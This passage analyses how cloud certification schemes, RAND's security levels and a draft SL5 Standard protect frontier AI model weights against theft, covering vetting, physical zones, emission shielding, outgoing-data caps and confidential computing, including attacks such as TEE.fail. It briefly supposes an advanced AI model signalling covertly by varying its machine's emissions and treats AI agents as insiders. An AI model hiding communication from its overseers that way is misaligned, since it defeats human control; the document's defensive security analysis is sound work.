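At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. The draft calls for technical enforcement, for example by dividing a cryptographic secret so that no one person can act alone. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected zones unescorted. They must escort vendors and SenL-4 employees throughout, and two authorized people must be present at all times. This is the escort model that failed to reassure the Pentagon, except that the escorts are the company's most trusted people. A clearance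 does not ensure that an escort can follow a technician's work, so the developer would have to test for that skill separately.

The company rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone changes role or monitoring raises a concern. RAND asks for screening every six months at SL3, two levels below SL5. The SL5 checks are presumably deeper, and continuous monitoring covers some of the time between them, but the draft does not explain the longer interval.

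Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited". A company can use only sources it can legally access, so it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts. The draft suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government, or new legislation. It treats dual authorization as especially important because vetting may fail. Developers also increasingly let AI agents work on systems that hold weights, and these agents are a newer kind of insider that background checks cannot screen.

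| | SecNumCloud 3.2 | FedRAMP High list | RAND SL3 | SL5 Standard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main group covered** | Provider's staff | Provider's staff | Developer's staff, and suppliers who could reach weights | Developer's staff and vendors |
| **Repeat screening** | No interval set | Every five years for some posts in the 2023 edition | Every six months for those with sensitive access | Every 18 to 13 months |
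| **Approval by two people** | Not required in general; supervision of some remote work and of visiting technicians | Not required | Required for sensitive code and full copies | Required for operations on weights |
| **Cap on people with access** | None | None | 100, 50 and 20, by type of access | None given as a number |
| **Insider threat program** | Not required by name | Not required | Required | Required |

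### Research speed, cost and privacy

Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's caps are a compromise that would still let 100 people run their own code, far more than the first group would accept.

Restricting access to the weights could seriously affect research. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, provide full access to the weights and so fail the SL3 test. Some of those affected would be safety researchers who examine models for hidden dangers. Better interfaces would reduce the conflict, but someone has to build them, and the approved functions may not cover a researcher's unusual question. The SL5 draft bars engineers from writing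 and running code interactively on systems with direct access to the weights. They must test and sign the code first, which could make a five-minute experiment take much longer, though the draft allows rapid prototyping elsewhere on the isolated network.

The objection is strongest for the few dozen people who develop a model's core methods, because their time is scarce and competitors may not accept the same delays. It is weaker for everyone else. Salespeople and website engineers do not need access to weights, so removing it would barely affect their work, and a developer has little excuse for leaving it in place.

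Staffing is also expensive. At SL3, RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A cloud provider also has to support customers around the clock, and its specialists are often spread across many countries. The escort system let Microsoft use engineers it already had instead of hiring cleared Americans with the same skills. A developer that wants a small, frequently screened group of administrators would probably have to pay for a dedicated service, which weakens the economic case for renting shared machines.

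Employees also have reasons to object to insider programs. These programs draw on personnel records because disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues sometimes precede a theft, and NIST warns that this raises significant privacy concerns. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But that figure covers only convicted thieves. If a company of 1,000 people had one thief, and 1 percent of its honest employees aroused suspicion, investigating everyone under suspicion would mean investigating about ten innocent people, with a 40 percent chance of also investigating the thief.

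Rules on foreign contacts and travel would most affect researchers with family abroad, who make up a large part of the AI workforce. If they feel under permanent suspicion, some may leave for a competitor with weaker security and take their knowledge with them. Employment and data protection law may also prohibit European developers from using American-style vetting. ANSSI requires that background checks comply with the law, and the SL5 draft leaves differences between jurisdictions to a separate document. Dual authorization and narrow interfaces avoid most of these problems because they restrict what everyone can do with the weights, without requiring the company to investigate anyone's private life.

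## Physical access, shielding and limits on data leaving

Limits on what employees may do with model weights work only if nobody can bypass them by plugging a storage device into a server or sending a copy out over the network. A developer therefore also has to keep unauthorized people, unapproved devices and outside networks away from the machines. The cloud schemes have detailed rules about people, fewer about networks and almost none about devices.

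### Doors and zones in a certified data center

SecNumCloud divides a provider's premises into public, private and sensitive zones. In chapter 11 of the rules, ANSSI reserves sensitive zones for the machines that run the service, so a developer's rented accelerators would be in one. Private zones can hold offices, development systems and administrators' workstations. Nothing that runs the service or gives access to it may be in a public zone. Loading bays count as public if outsiders can enter them unaccompanied.

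Entering a private zone requires at least one proof of identity, such as a badge, a code or a fingerprint, and entering a sensitive zone requires two. No sensitive zone may open directly onto a public one, so an intruder would have to get through at least two controlled doors. Staff accompany visitors throughout, and the provider must be able to detect unauthorized entry. It must also log entries to sensitive zones and review the logs at least monthly. A monthly review would help investigators but would probably come too late to stop a theft.

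ANSSI also requires providers to protect cables against interception and to keep production machines physically separate from development and test systems. Customers' data and equipment may leave the site only with written permission from the provider's management. A dishonest employee could ignore this rule, and chapter 11 doesn't ban phones and private storage devices from sensitive zones or require guards to search people on the way out.

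FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, a page of its online rules, lists NIST's 51 controls on this subject and the classes they apply to. Under the older Rev5 path, Class D includes 26 of them, 12 of which cover power, lighting, fire, temperature or water. Most of the others are about who can get in. Class B providers must keep a list of authorized people, check them at the door, escort visitors and control equipment entering or leaving. Class C adds alarms, surveillance equipment and control over access to network cables. Class D also requires checks and monitoring at the machines themselves, so a building badge should not automatically open the server room.

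All of FedRAMP's classes omit several controls that matter for weights. Providers do not have to post guards around the clock, check for equipment or information leaving the building, fit lockable casings or protect hardware against tampering. Many large data centers probably have some of these protections anyway, but a developer would have to ask for evidence beyond the certificate. A C5 report may reveal even less if it excludes the company that runs the building.

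### From a guarded building to an isolated network

For SL2, RAND accepts the guarded data centers of standard cloud providers. At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines must include at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, a requirement that SecNumCloud's zones roughly meet. But RAND also requires the developer to handle security itself or use a high-end professional service, rather than leave it to the building's owner. Cloud customers rarely choose the guards, so a developer would have to find out who employs them and negotiate if necessary.

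SL3 also calls for regular sweeps of the premises, for example every hour for intruders and every month for unauthorized devices. A sweep can find a device left by someone with a valid badge, whom door controls would let in. Neither SecNumCloud's chapter 11 nor FedRAMP's list of physical controls requires sweeps for devices.

The weights must also be on machines that no other organization uses. ANSSI asks only for "appropriate" separation between customers, which a provider can achieve with software. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* requires providers in Classes C and D to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources, but does not prohibit sharing them. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because a developer that rents thousands of accelerators can ask for whole machines in its contract.

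At SL4, RAND requires any cloud service to keep the developer's hardware in at least a separate room, so dedicated machines alone are not enough. The machines should not be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall shared with an untrusted space. Guards and electronic systems must together prevent one or even two people from entering without further approval.

No one may bring phones, laptops or USB sticks into or near the SL4 room. The developer also removes cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines and blocks or removes their USB ports. These rules would disrupt ordinary cloud maintenance, since technicians often bring a laptop to diagnose a faulty server. A provider would need special tools and procedures for one customer's room, which helps explain why RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could reach SL4.

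At SL5, weights that are not serving users stay on an isolated network. Security staff supervise everyone who enters and regularly inspect the devices inside. RAND would not let engineers connect an outside device to this network even to fix a critical production problem. Cloud providers usually allow this because they promise customers that the service will stay available.

Customers also need to reach a standard cloud service over a network. A provider could build an isolated site for one developer, but its existing certificate would provide little assurance about that site. Isolation also does not solve the problem for weights used to serve the public. RAND concluded in 2024 that developers would need new, specialized hardware to run commercial models under SL5 rules.

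### Shielding against electromagnetic leakage

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals and cause small changes in their power supply, and both can reveal something about the data they process. The US government calls both this leakage and protection against it TEMPEST. RAND's rules on windows, walls and shared rooms at SL4 cover only the simplest cases. The SL5 Standard goes much further by adapting ICD 705, the directive for rooms where US agencies handle classified intelligence.

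Thiergart and colleagues put every system with network access to the protected weights or secrets inside a "Red Zone" with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. Soundproofing prevents eavesdropping, and windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. The walls block radio signals, and separate power equipment prevents anyone from learning about the computations through the electricity supply. No wireless devices, cameras or microphones may enter. Every entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person.

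Inside a Red Zone, systems that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks. The specification requires the shielding to weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion. The draft gives two reasons for this second layer: states can extract information from emissions, and an advanced AI model might try to communicate by varying its machine's emissions.

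It is uncertain whether this shielding is worth its cost for protecting weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how capable states are at exploiting side channels, and it would be hard to send terabytes over a faint signal. The shielding may do more to protect the keys that decrypt stored weights, since a typical key is only 32 bytes. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much the racks must weaken signals, or whether systems with direct access to weights need a separate rack, room or building. The parts of ICD 705 that apply also depend on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research.

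The cloud schemes have almost no comparable requirements. FedRAMP omits PE-19, NIST's control on electromagnetic leakage, from every class, and SecNumCloud's physical chapter does not mention emissions. Their closest requirements concern cables. SecNumCloud requires protection against interception, and FedRAMP requires control over access to transmission lines in Classes C and D. The SL5 draft requires hardened conduits and alarms for all traffic from weight systems that leaves a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary rules for intelligence facilities require these only for unencrypted traffic.

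### Checking the hardware supply chain

A locked and shielded room offers little protection if the equipment was compromised before it arrived. At SL3, RAND asks developers to buy from reviewed suppliers and avoid those accused of espionage. At SL4, hardware needs an audit of its built-in code, and at SL5 the developer should make it in-house or get it from an extremely reliable source. No AI developer could easily replace its entire accelerator supply, so how strict the SL5 rule is will probably depend on what "extremely reliable" means.

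Thiergart and colleagues describe the checks in more detail. Developers would keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors and use lists of approved manufacturers. They would test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the security features work as specified. Critical hardware would also be physically inspected before use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

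Testing a sample works well for finding design faults, which every unit shares, but it is likely to miss tampering with only a few units. If 5 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 had been altered and the developer inspected 100 at random, it would have only about a 5% chance of finding one, even if inspectors could always recognize an altered unit. A developer therefore also has to control how equipment travels from the factory.

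The cloud schemes cover supply-chain checks more clearly than shielding. NIST's High baseline, on which FedRAMP built its own High list, already includes inspection for tampering and measures against counterfeit parts. ANSSI requires a provider to list everyone who contributes to the service, including air-conditioning suppliers, and to hold them to a level of security at least equal to the provider's own. It also requires the provider to check that software updates are authentic and harmless. But its chapter on suppliers relies on contracts and audits and does not require anyone to physically inspect chips.

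The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. A developer that rents space in an existing building also inherits the provider's past decisions about walls, power supplies and chip purchases.

### A hard limit on outgoing data

Limiting how much data can leave over a network also helps protect model weights, because they are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they used. The defender does not need to recognize the attack or know which software flaw made it possible.

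RAND proposes such a limit at SL3 for researchers who run their own code on the weights. In its example, the server can send out no more than 400 KB an hour. For a model that takes up 1 TB, the annual total is:

400 KB × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 GB, or about 0.35% of the model.

This is below the ceiling of 1% of the weights per year that RAND suggests for this interface. The ceiling applies to all researchers combined, so recruiting a second researcher would not help a thief get more data through the same connection. RAND was unsure whether such a small part of a model is useful to anyone, but warned that this could change.

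RAND's example also gives 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second, when the correct figure is about 110 bytes per second, or nearly 900 bits. RAND suggests that each researcher could receive a monthly allowance of 1 GB, but one person who used it all would take out 12 GB in a year, more than 1% of a 1 TB model. The allowances therefore make sense only under a lower limit for the whole interface, or for a much larger model.

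RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, and preferably smaller still, because a thief needs less data than the full file. A less precise copy of the weights can still work well, part of a model might be dangerous by itself, and researchers may find more ways to shrink the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) gives further reason for a wide safety margin but ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. The 0.35% in the example is a share of the full terabyte, so a developer would have to recalculate it for the smaller size before relying on it.

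At SL4, the limit covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world. RAND suggests a ceiling of 5% of the weights per year for these connections combined, but says the exact figure needs more research. Hardware must enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited capacity, because an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can change a software setting but not a cable's capacity.

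A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying weights out on a portable drive, so it works only alongside physical security. It also cannot protect a decryption key, which is small enough to send without exceeding any practical limit.

### What the cloud schemes require instead

Section 12.14 of SecNumCloud covers only outgoing data from the provider's own technical infrastructure, such as billing information and logs for investigating incidents. ANSSI requires the provider to be able to inspect this data and delete anything that could compromise customers' data. The inspection must take place on dedicated equipment in a separate part of the network and leave a record.

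This rule covers a route that a developer could easily overlook, since the provider's management systems may still send data elsewhere after the developer has restricted its own rented machines. But section 12.14 does not apply to the customer's own traffic, and it sets no limit on volume. Chapter 13 requires probes that can detect security incidents on connections to outside networks, but it also doesn't limit how much data may pass.

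FedRAMP's closest control is SC-7(10), which is included only in Class D. It requires providers to "prevent the exfiltration of information", meaning its unauthorized removal, and to carry out exfiltration tests. As written, this goes further than monitoring, but FedRAMP doesn't specify how or how often to run the tests. The techniques in NIST's commentary on the control include looking for unusual traffic, closing unneeded connections and scanning for sensitive data, but the commentary doesn't list a limit on the volume of data leaving.

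Neither SecNumCloud's rules on outgoing traffic nor SC-7(10) requires a physical cap on outgoing data, though a provider could choose to use one to meet SC-7(10). NIST's catalogue also has a control for reducing the capacity of hidden communication channels, SC-31(2), but FedRAMP leaves it out of all its classes. A physical cap would limit the loss even if monitoring failed to recognize a theft in time.

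Thiergart and colleagues add a requirement to the same NIST control, SC-7(10), that FedRAMP leaves out. Their version requires hardware to limit how much data can leave a "Weight Enclave", the isolated group of systems with direct access to the weights. Monitoring and incident response remain as further layers. The draft does not yet give a figure for the limit, but it shows that a certification scheme could introduce one by tightening an existing control.

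A developer that rents cloud machines cannot install such a cap on its own. It can restrict those machines with software, but only the provider can change the cables and close the other routes out of the building. The table compares this protection with the others.

| Protection | SecNumCloud 3.2 | FedRAMP Class D under Rev5 | RAND | SL5 Standard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doors** | Two controlled doors in effect | Checks at the building and at the machines | Two locked doors or checkpoints at SL3 | Vestibules at every Red Zone entrance |
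| **Machines and rooms** | Customers may share | Customers may share | Own machines at SL3, own room at SL4 | Own Red Zones |
| **Portable devices** | No ban in the physical rules | No ban in the physical controls | Sweeps at SL3, ban at SL4 | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones |
| **Emissions** | Not in the physical rules | Not required | Simple precautions at SL4, advanced ones at SL5 | Shielded zones and racks |
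| **Hardware supply** | Contracts and audits of suppliers | Inspection and anti-counterfeit measures, following NIST's High baseline | Reviewed suppliers at SL3, code audits at SL4 | Tests, inspections and approved manufacturers |
| **Outside networks** | Allowed, with separation and probes | Allowed, with controlled connections | Few managed connections at SL4, isolation at SL5 except for production | None |
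| **Outgoing data** | Inspection of the provider's own output | Prevention and tests, method left open | 1% a year for one research interface at SL3, 5% for all connections at SL4 | Hardware cap, figure undecided |

### Do output limits work, and what do they cost?

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought legitimate users would hardly notice them. Others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm legitimate use. Since then, several researchers have sided with the supporters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting outgoing data, as Anthropic already does. It also suggests that inference servers send messages only in reply to incoming requests, so a compromised server cannot start sending data by itself.

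The sceptics have a stronger case that limits on data leaving would restrict service than that they would fail to protect the weights. For a 1 TB model, a limit of 5% of the model's size a year would allow about 1.6 KB per second to leave. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 400 tokens per second across all users, far less than a popular commercial service produces. A larger model would get a proportionally larger allowance, and a developer could run more protected sites, but each site would hold another copy of the weights to guard.

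Better compression of the model's answers could ease this conflict. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text compresses very well and weights generally do not, so defenders can compress outgoing text and set a stricter limit on outgoing data. It also proposes that the most capable model only give short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full text for the user. This would allow a very tight limit on data leaving the stronger model, but some of that model's ability could be lost.

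Limits on outgoing data are easier to accept for AI models that a developer uses internally. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results before they leave the enclave, for example by removing the model's reasoning text. The most capable model could also write plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. This approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs a developer needs, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not.

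That assumption does not hold when a model is trained across several data centers. The sites repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model, so a limit low enough to stop a copy from leaving would also stop the training. The SL5 draft requires each enclave to be in a single facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. Staff must move larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media.

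Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make distributed training infeasible. They offer a speculative alternative in which sites that train a model by reinforcement learning would exchange updates once a day on physical media. It is unclear whether developers could work this way without losing too much speed, and the rule would favour those that can fit a whole training run into one facility. Sensitive data would also have to be transported on storage media, and its security would depend on the courier, the encryption and who holds the key.

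## Confidential computing and control of the keys

Encryption protects weights on a courier's disk, but they must be decrypted before an accelerator can use them. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines. That memory would include the decrypted weights and the key used to decrypt them.

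Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by moving decryption into a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE can protect either a single program or a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. AI work generally needs a protected virtual machine, because single-program TEEs don't support accelerators. Customers can also move existing software into a protected virtual machine without rewriting it. But much more code runs inside the protected area than in a single-program TEE, and a flaw in any of it could expose the weights.

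### How weights pass through a protected machine

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on rented accelerators without letting the provider read the weights. The developer encrypts the weights with a key the provider does not have, then uploads them.

The provider then starts a TEE and loads the inference program. The hardware measures the program, usually by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The program arrives unencrypted, so the developer cannot hide the key inside it. The TEE has to obtain the key later, after proving which program it is running.

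Remote attestation supplies this proof. The chip produces a report containing the program's measurement, the processor model, the firmware version and the chip's identification number. It signs the report with a secret key held in the hardware, and the chip's maker vouches for that key with a certificate. The developer checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the report with what it expected. It has to check both the chip and the program, because a genuine chip may be running a tampered program, and the right program may be running outside a TEE, where an administrator can read its memory.

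If everything matches, the developer's key service releases the key. The report can include a session key for an encrypted connection, so that only the TEE that produced the report can read the reply. The program fetches the weights, decrypts them inside the TEE, computes an answer, encrypts it and sends it to the user. The processor encrypts data before writing it to ordinary memory. The accelerators must also belong to the protected area, since they need the weights in readable form.

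| Step | Whom it keeps out | Whom the developer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Storage administrators and thieves who take disks | Whoever holds the key |
| Remote attestation | Anyone who swaps the program or runs it outside a TEE | The chip maker and its suppliers, and whoever approves programs |
| Release of the key | The provider, unless it runs the key service | The key service's operators |
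| Decryption and computation | Other customers and, in principle, the provider's administrators | The chip's designers and the authors of all code in the TEE |
| Encrypted output | Anyone watching the network | The authors of the inference program |

An employee who could add a program to the approved list could add one that copies out the weights, and attestation would then succeed. Changes to the list therefore need the same two-person approval as access to the weights. Mistakes could also do damage, because a TEE will run a badly written inference program without correcting its flaws.

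### Why holding the keys is not enough

Many cloud companies offer "bring your own key". The customer creates the key and places it in the provider's key service, which uses it on the customer's behalf. ANSSI points out that the customer must still trust the provider to use the key properly. The customer can delete the key, which stops further decryption of the stored file but does not affect any decrypted copy that someone has already made.

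A developer can instead keep the key outside the provider's systems and release it each time a machine starts. The developer then controls when decryption happens. But if the key is sent to an ordinary virtual machine, the provider's administrators can read both the key and the weights from memory, and so could a provider acting under a foreign legal order.

Keys held by the developer protect weights in use only if the key service requires a valid attestation before releasing a key and someone other than the cloud provider runs that service. In October 2025 ANSSI knew of no hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys) that could check attestations itself, so developers had to build the check separately. Separating the key service from the cloud provider also makes outages more likely, since the model goes offline if the cloud, the key service or the link between them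 fails.

Providers sell "confidential services", such as databases said to run inside TEEs, but the provider still controls the service and customers cannot meaningfully attest it. ANSSI advises treating these services with the same caution as the ordinary versions. A developer would also lose most of the benefit of its own TEE if its program passed sensitive data to the provider's ordinary database or monitoring tools.

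RAND's stricter rule at SL4 requires the TEE to generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, so no key service holds a copy that could leak. This also avoids the risk of sharing one key among many servers. In a hypothetical case where 500 servers share a key and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 39 percent. The leaked key would decrypt the whole file, even if each server held only part of a very large model's weights.

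RAND's rule fits badly with how clouds work. ANSSI expects most cloud customers to fetch keys from outside because this lets them move work between physical machines. If the key exists in only one chip, the work cannot move, and the encrypted copy becomes useless when the chip fails. The developer must then reload the weights from another protected copy. At SL5, RAND forbids any means of recovering a lost key, which a developer could hardly accept unless it had other copies of the weights.

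### What attestation can miss

Attestation helps only if the developer can account for all the code inside the TEE, and in 2025 ANSSI found no cloud offering for confidential virtual machines that allowed this. The provider usually supplies the first software that runs when the machine starts, often without letting customers inspect it. Checks also tend to stop once the operating system has loaded, before they reach the application that would handle the weights. A dishonest administrator could use either gap to introduce altered code.

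Trusted platform modules, security chips found in many computers, are an older technology with a similar weakness. According to Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), they can guarantee that a machine started in a known state, but the guarantee lasts only until the machine loads unknown software, which it inevitably will.

Developers can avoid several of these problems by renting whole physical machines and controlling the software from the first step. ANSSI says this is already possible but requires expert engineering. Frontier developers have more of that expertise than most cloud customers, and RAND's SL3 rules out sharing machines with other organizations.

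The connection that carries the key may also be vulnerable. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. The researchers found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. A key service that relied on an affected connection might send its key to that machine. ANSSI encourages providers to adopt open protocols of this general kind, so the finding matters for future as well as current products.

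An ordinary operating system is designed to trust the hardware it runs on, whereas software in a TEE has to treat everything the provider's machine supplies as potentially hostile. ANSSI concludes that attackers and researchers have regularly found ways to bypass TEE protections in the ten years since the technology emerged.

Chip makers can fix many of these flaws with updates, and the developer can protect itself by refusing to send keys to machines that lack them. Leaks through a program's timing and pattern of memory use, which can reveal information about the data it handles, are harder to stop, and chip makers do not claim to prevent them all.

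### What the cloud schemes require

FedRAMP requires cryptography validated under FIPS 140, the US federal standard for encryption modules, as Thiergart and colleagues note. Because an independent laboratory tests the module, validation is good evidence that the encryption works correctly. It does not show who can obtain the key or whether the weights are readable in memory.

Two controls in NIST's catalogue come closer to what weights need. SC-28(3) covers protected storage for keys, and SC-49 covers hardware-enforced separation. The SL5 draft applies both to accelerators, but NIST's High baseline includes neither. FedRAMP could adopt these existing controls instead of writing new ones, as it could for limits on outgoing data.

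Chapter 10 of SecNumCloud requires providers to encrypt stored data so that nobody can recover it from a reused resource or a discarded disk. ANSSI gives several acceptable methods, most of which involve at least one key per customer. The provider may hold all these keys, but it must protect them in a secure software or hardware container or on a separate medium, so hardware protection is optional. The chapter also sets standards for encrypted network traffic but has no rule on encrypting data while it is in use.

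One provision could make attestation difficult. The provider's technical infrastructure may use only public-key certificates from an authority in an EU member state, and the provider must be present when that authority generates its master keys. Attestation relies on certificates from the chip maker, and the leading makers of server processors are not European. The provision might exclude these certificates if read strictly, but ANSSI could interpret it as covering only the provider's own systems.

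ANSSI also says that confidential computing is not enough to meet SecNumCloud's rules on foreign law. An American-owned provider therefore cannot offer TEEs as a substitute for European ownership. This is reasonable as long as administrators can still exploit gaps in attestation, although a provider that could not read the weights would have little to hand over.

Germany has gone further. According to KPMG, the BSI increased the number of C5 controls on key management from two in the 2020 edition to 14 in 2026, and added controls on confidential computing. The new criteria, as summarized by the consultancy KolTEQ in *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), require providers to process sensitive data in hardware-based TEEs and use technical safeguards to block their own access to customers' data and keys. Providers must also let customers verify the TEE's identity, its state and the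 code it runs. Security reviews and penetration tests then check whether the safeguards work.

C5:2026 grades attestation from weak, where the provider manages it, to very strong, where the customer verifies a fully trusted environment. If the provider checks its own machines, a dishonest administrator may be able to influence the result, so weak attestation gives model weights little protection from the provider. Six months before the BSI published the criteria, ANSSI could not find cloud offerings that met the requirements of the higher grades.

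The provider also documents which parts of its cloud confidential computing protects. A developer would have to check that these include the accelerators it uses, since protecting only the servers' CPUs would leave the weights exposed. A C5 report issued this winter may still follow the 2020 edition, which doesn't cover confidential computing.

The draft EUCS builds on that older edition, so unless the EU adds something similar, a provider could probably obtain a Substantial certificate without encrypting data during use.

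### What accelerators would have to do

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported confidential computing. RAND includes it at SL4 "when available" and, besides the condition on keys, requires that the TEE resist physical attack and run only code that the developer has specified, audited and signed. That code may output the model's answers but never the weights or the key. In mid-2024, RAND described the technology as not yet ready for production on accelerators and noted that existing versions did not protect against physical attack.

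Thiergart and colleagues describe what the chips themselves would need. In an ordinary server, the host (the main processor and its operating system) controls the accelerators. The SL5 draft would make each accelerator a separate security domain that protects the weights even after an attacker has taken over the host. The accelerator would control which parts of its memory the host can read. It would cut off the host's access before decrypting anything and restore it only after encrypting the results.

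Each accelerator would also have an identity key installed at the factory and its own key store, which the host could not reach. Large models run on many accelerators, so the chips would check one another's identities and encrypt the data passing between them. They would run only signed code and would detect tampering, perhaps erasing their secrets when they did. Under the draft, chip makers would also guard against tampering during manufacture, because a hidden change to the chip could defeat every other protection.

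Even if all code must be signed, a compromised host might leak data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the accelerator check the order of operations, or approving only larger blocks of code that someone has verified as a whole. They have not established that either method would work for training and research as well as for inference.

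Current products fall short of these demands. Thiergart and colleagues found that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the server's main processor. Another company may have made that processor, and a flaw in it could undermine the protection of weights on the accelerator. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC avoids this dependence, which suggests that it is an engineering choice. But new security features take years to reach finished chips, and the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

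For SL5, RAND goes further and proposes keeping the weights permanently inside a device modelled on a hardware security module. The device could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI and listed basic open questions, including how a developer would copy weights to more devices when demand rose.

RAND also calls for a tamper-proof enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels. The error would need to be corrected before the proposal became a rule.

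| | Keys | Weights during use |
|---|---|---|
| **FedRAMP** | Validated cryptography | No specific requirement for encryption in the High list |
| **SecNumCloud 3.2** | Protected by software, hardware or a separate medium; the provider may hold them | No rule in chapter 10 |
| **C5:2020** | Two controls on key management | No dedicated criteria |
| **C5:2026** | 14 controls on key management | TEEs and attestation, in several grades |
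| **EUCS (draft)** | Probably close to C5:2020 at Substantial | Probably no requirement at Substantial |
| **RAND SL4** | Generated in the TEE and kept there | A TEE that resists physical attack and runs only audited, signed code |
| **SL5 Standard draft** | In a store on the accelerator that the host cannot reach | Isolation controlled by the accelerator, with tamper protection |

### Physical attacks and the makers' replies

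According to ANSSI, chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim for their TEEs. This exclusion may be acceptable to a company worried about remote hackers, but a developer that rents machines has more reason to worry, because the provider's technicians handle the hardware every day.

The exclusion has practical consequences. BadRAM, an attack that academics presented in 2025, undermined the protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines by tampering with memory hardware. AMD responded with firmware updates.

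TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, was more serious. With physical access to a server, the researchers extracted secret keys, including attestation keys, from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. They also showed that the stolen keys could undermine attestation for NVIDIA's accelerators, so a machine could appear protected when it was not. AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks were outside the scope of its product. Intel likewise said the work did not change its position on such attacks.

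The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, which is the budget RAND gives to OC1, its weakest class of attacker. The work required far more skill than an OC1 amateur has, but a capable insider could afford the equipment. The demonstrations took place in laboratories and are not evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way.

The makers' position is defensible for a general-purpose product, since protecting every server against someone who can open it would be expensive. But guarded rooms and supervised technicians must then provide some of the protection that customers may expect from the chip. ANSSI goes further and tells customers who fear a targeted attack by their provider to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware in a controlled building.

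Developers can limit the damage from stolen attestation keys. Each attestation report identifies a particular chip, so the key service can accept reports only from a list of chips whose locations the developer has confirmed. It would then reject a report from any other chip, even one with a valid signature.

### Whether to make confidential computing mandatory

Germany's digital health agency, gematik, already requires TEEs for several uses, including electronic patient records, and the infrastructure provider must be technically unable to access the cryptographic keys. A similar rule for model weights would help most against hackers who take over the provider's management software and against other customers on the same machine. Such hackers could be a serious threat even on dedicated hardware.

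It would also help against some insiders, because an administrator with no hacking skill could no longer copy weights by reading a server's memory. However, ANSSI judges confidential computing not secure enough against "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks". RAND's experts were more enthusiastic, but RAND's conditions call for a TEE with physical protection that manufacturers do not offer, whereas ANSSI assessed the products on sale.

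Confidential computing would help even less against a state. An intelligence service that recruited a technician could attack the hardware, and one with enough influence over a chip maker or its suppliers might obtain the secret keys that attestation depends on. Chip makers also exclude this second threat from their threat models. Confidential computing might force an OC4 attacker to spend more time or take greater risks, but it would not by itself bring a cloud up to SL4, and current products give no good reason to rely on it against OC5.

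The rule would not protect against the developer's own researchers if they worked with the weights elsewhere. It suits inference best, because a finished model can run for months on a small, fixed set of programs, while research constantly needs new code.

The wording of the rule would matter as much as whether it was mandatory. If the rule required only TEEs, a provider could comply while managing the attestation itself and protecting its processors but not its accelerators. To keep the provider away from the weights, the rule would have to cover the accelerators, let the developer verify all the code, and prevent the provider from controlling the key service. These requirements would raise costs and remove some of the remote administration tools that make rented machines convenient.

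Assessors would have trouble checking compliance. In 2025 ANSSI reported that no TEE for remote computing had been through a Common Criteria evaluation, and that no agreed profile existed for one. An international standard is also at an early stage. Its first part, *ISO/IEC DIS 25093-1* (2026), covers only an overview and concepts, and DIN lists it as a draft open for public comment until 3 September 2026.

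If a regulator required RAND's physical protection today, developers would have no commercial accelerator to rent. The regulator could instead require existing confidential computing technology and strict control of the server room now, and set a date after which new accelerators must resist physical attack. This would give chip makers a commercial reason to add the protection, since they currently rely on building security to provide it.

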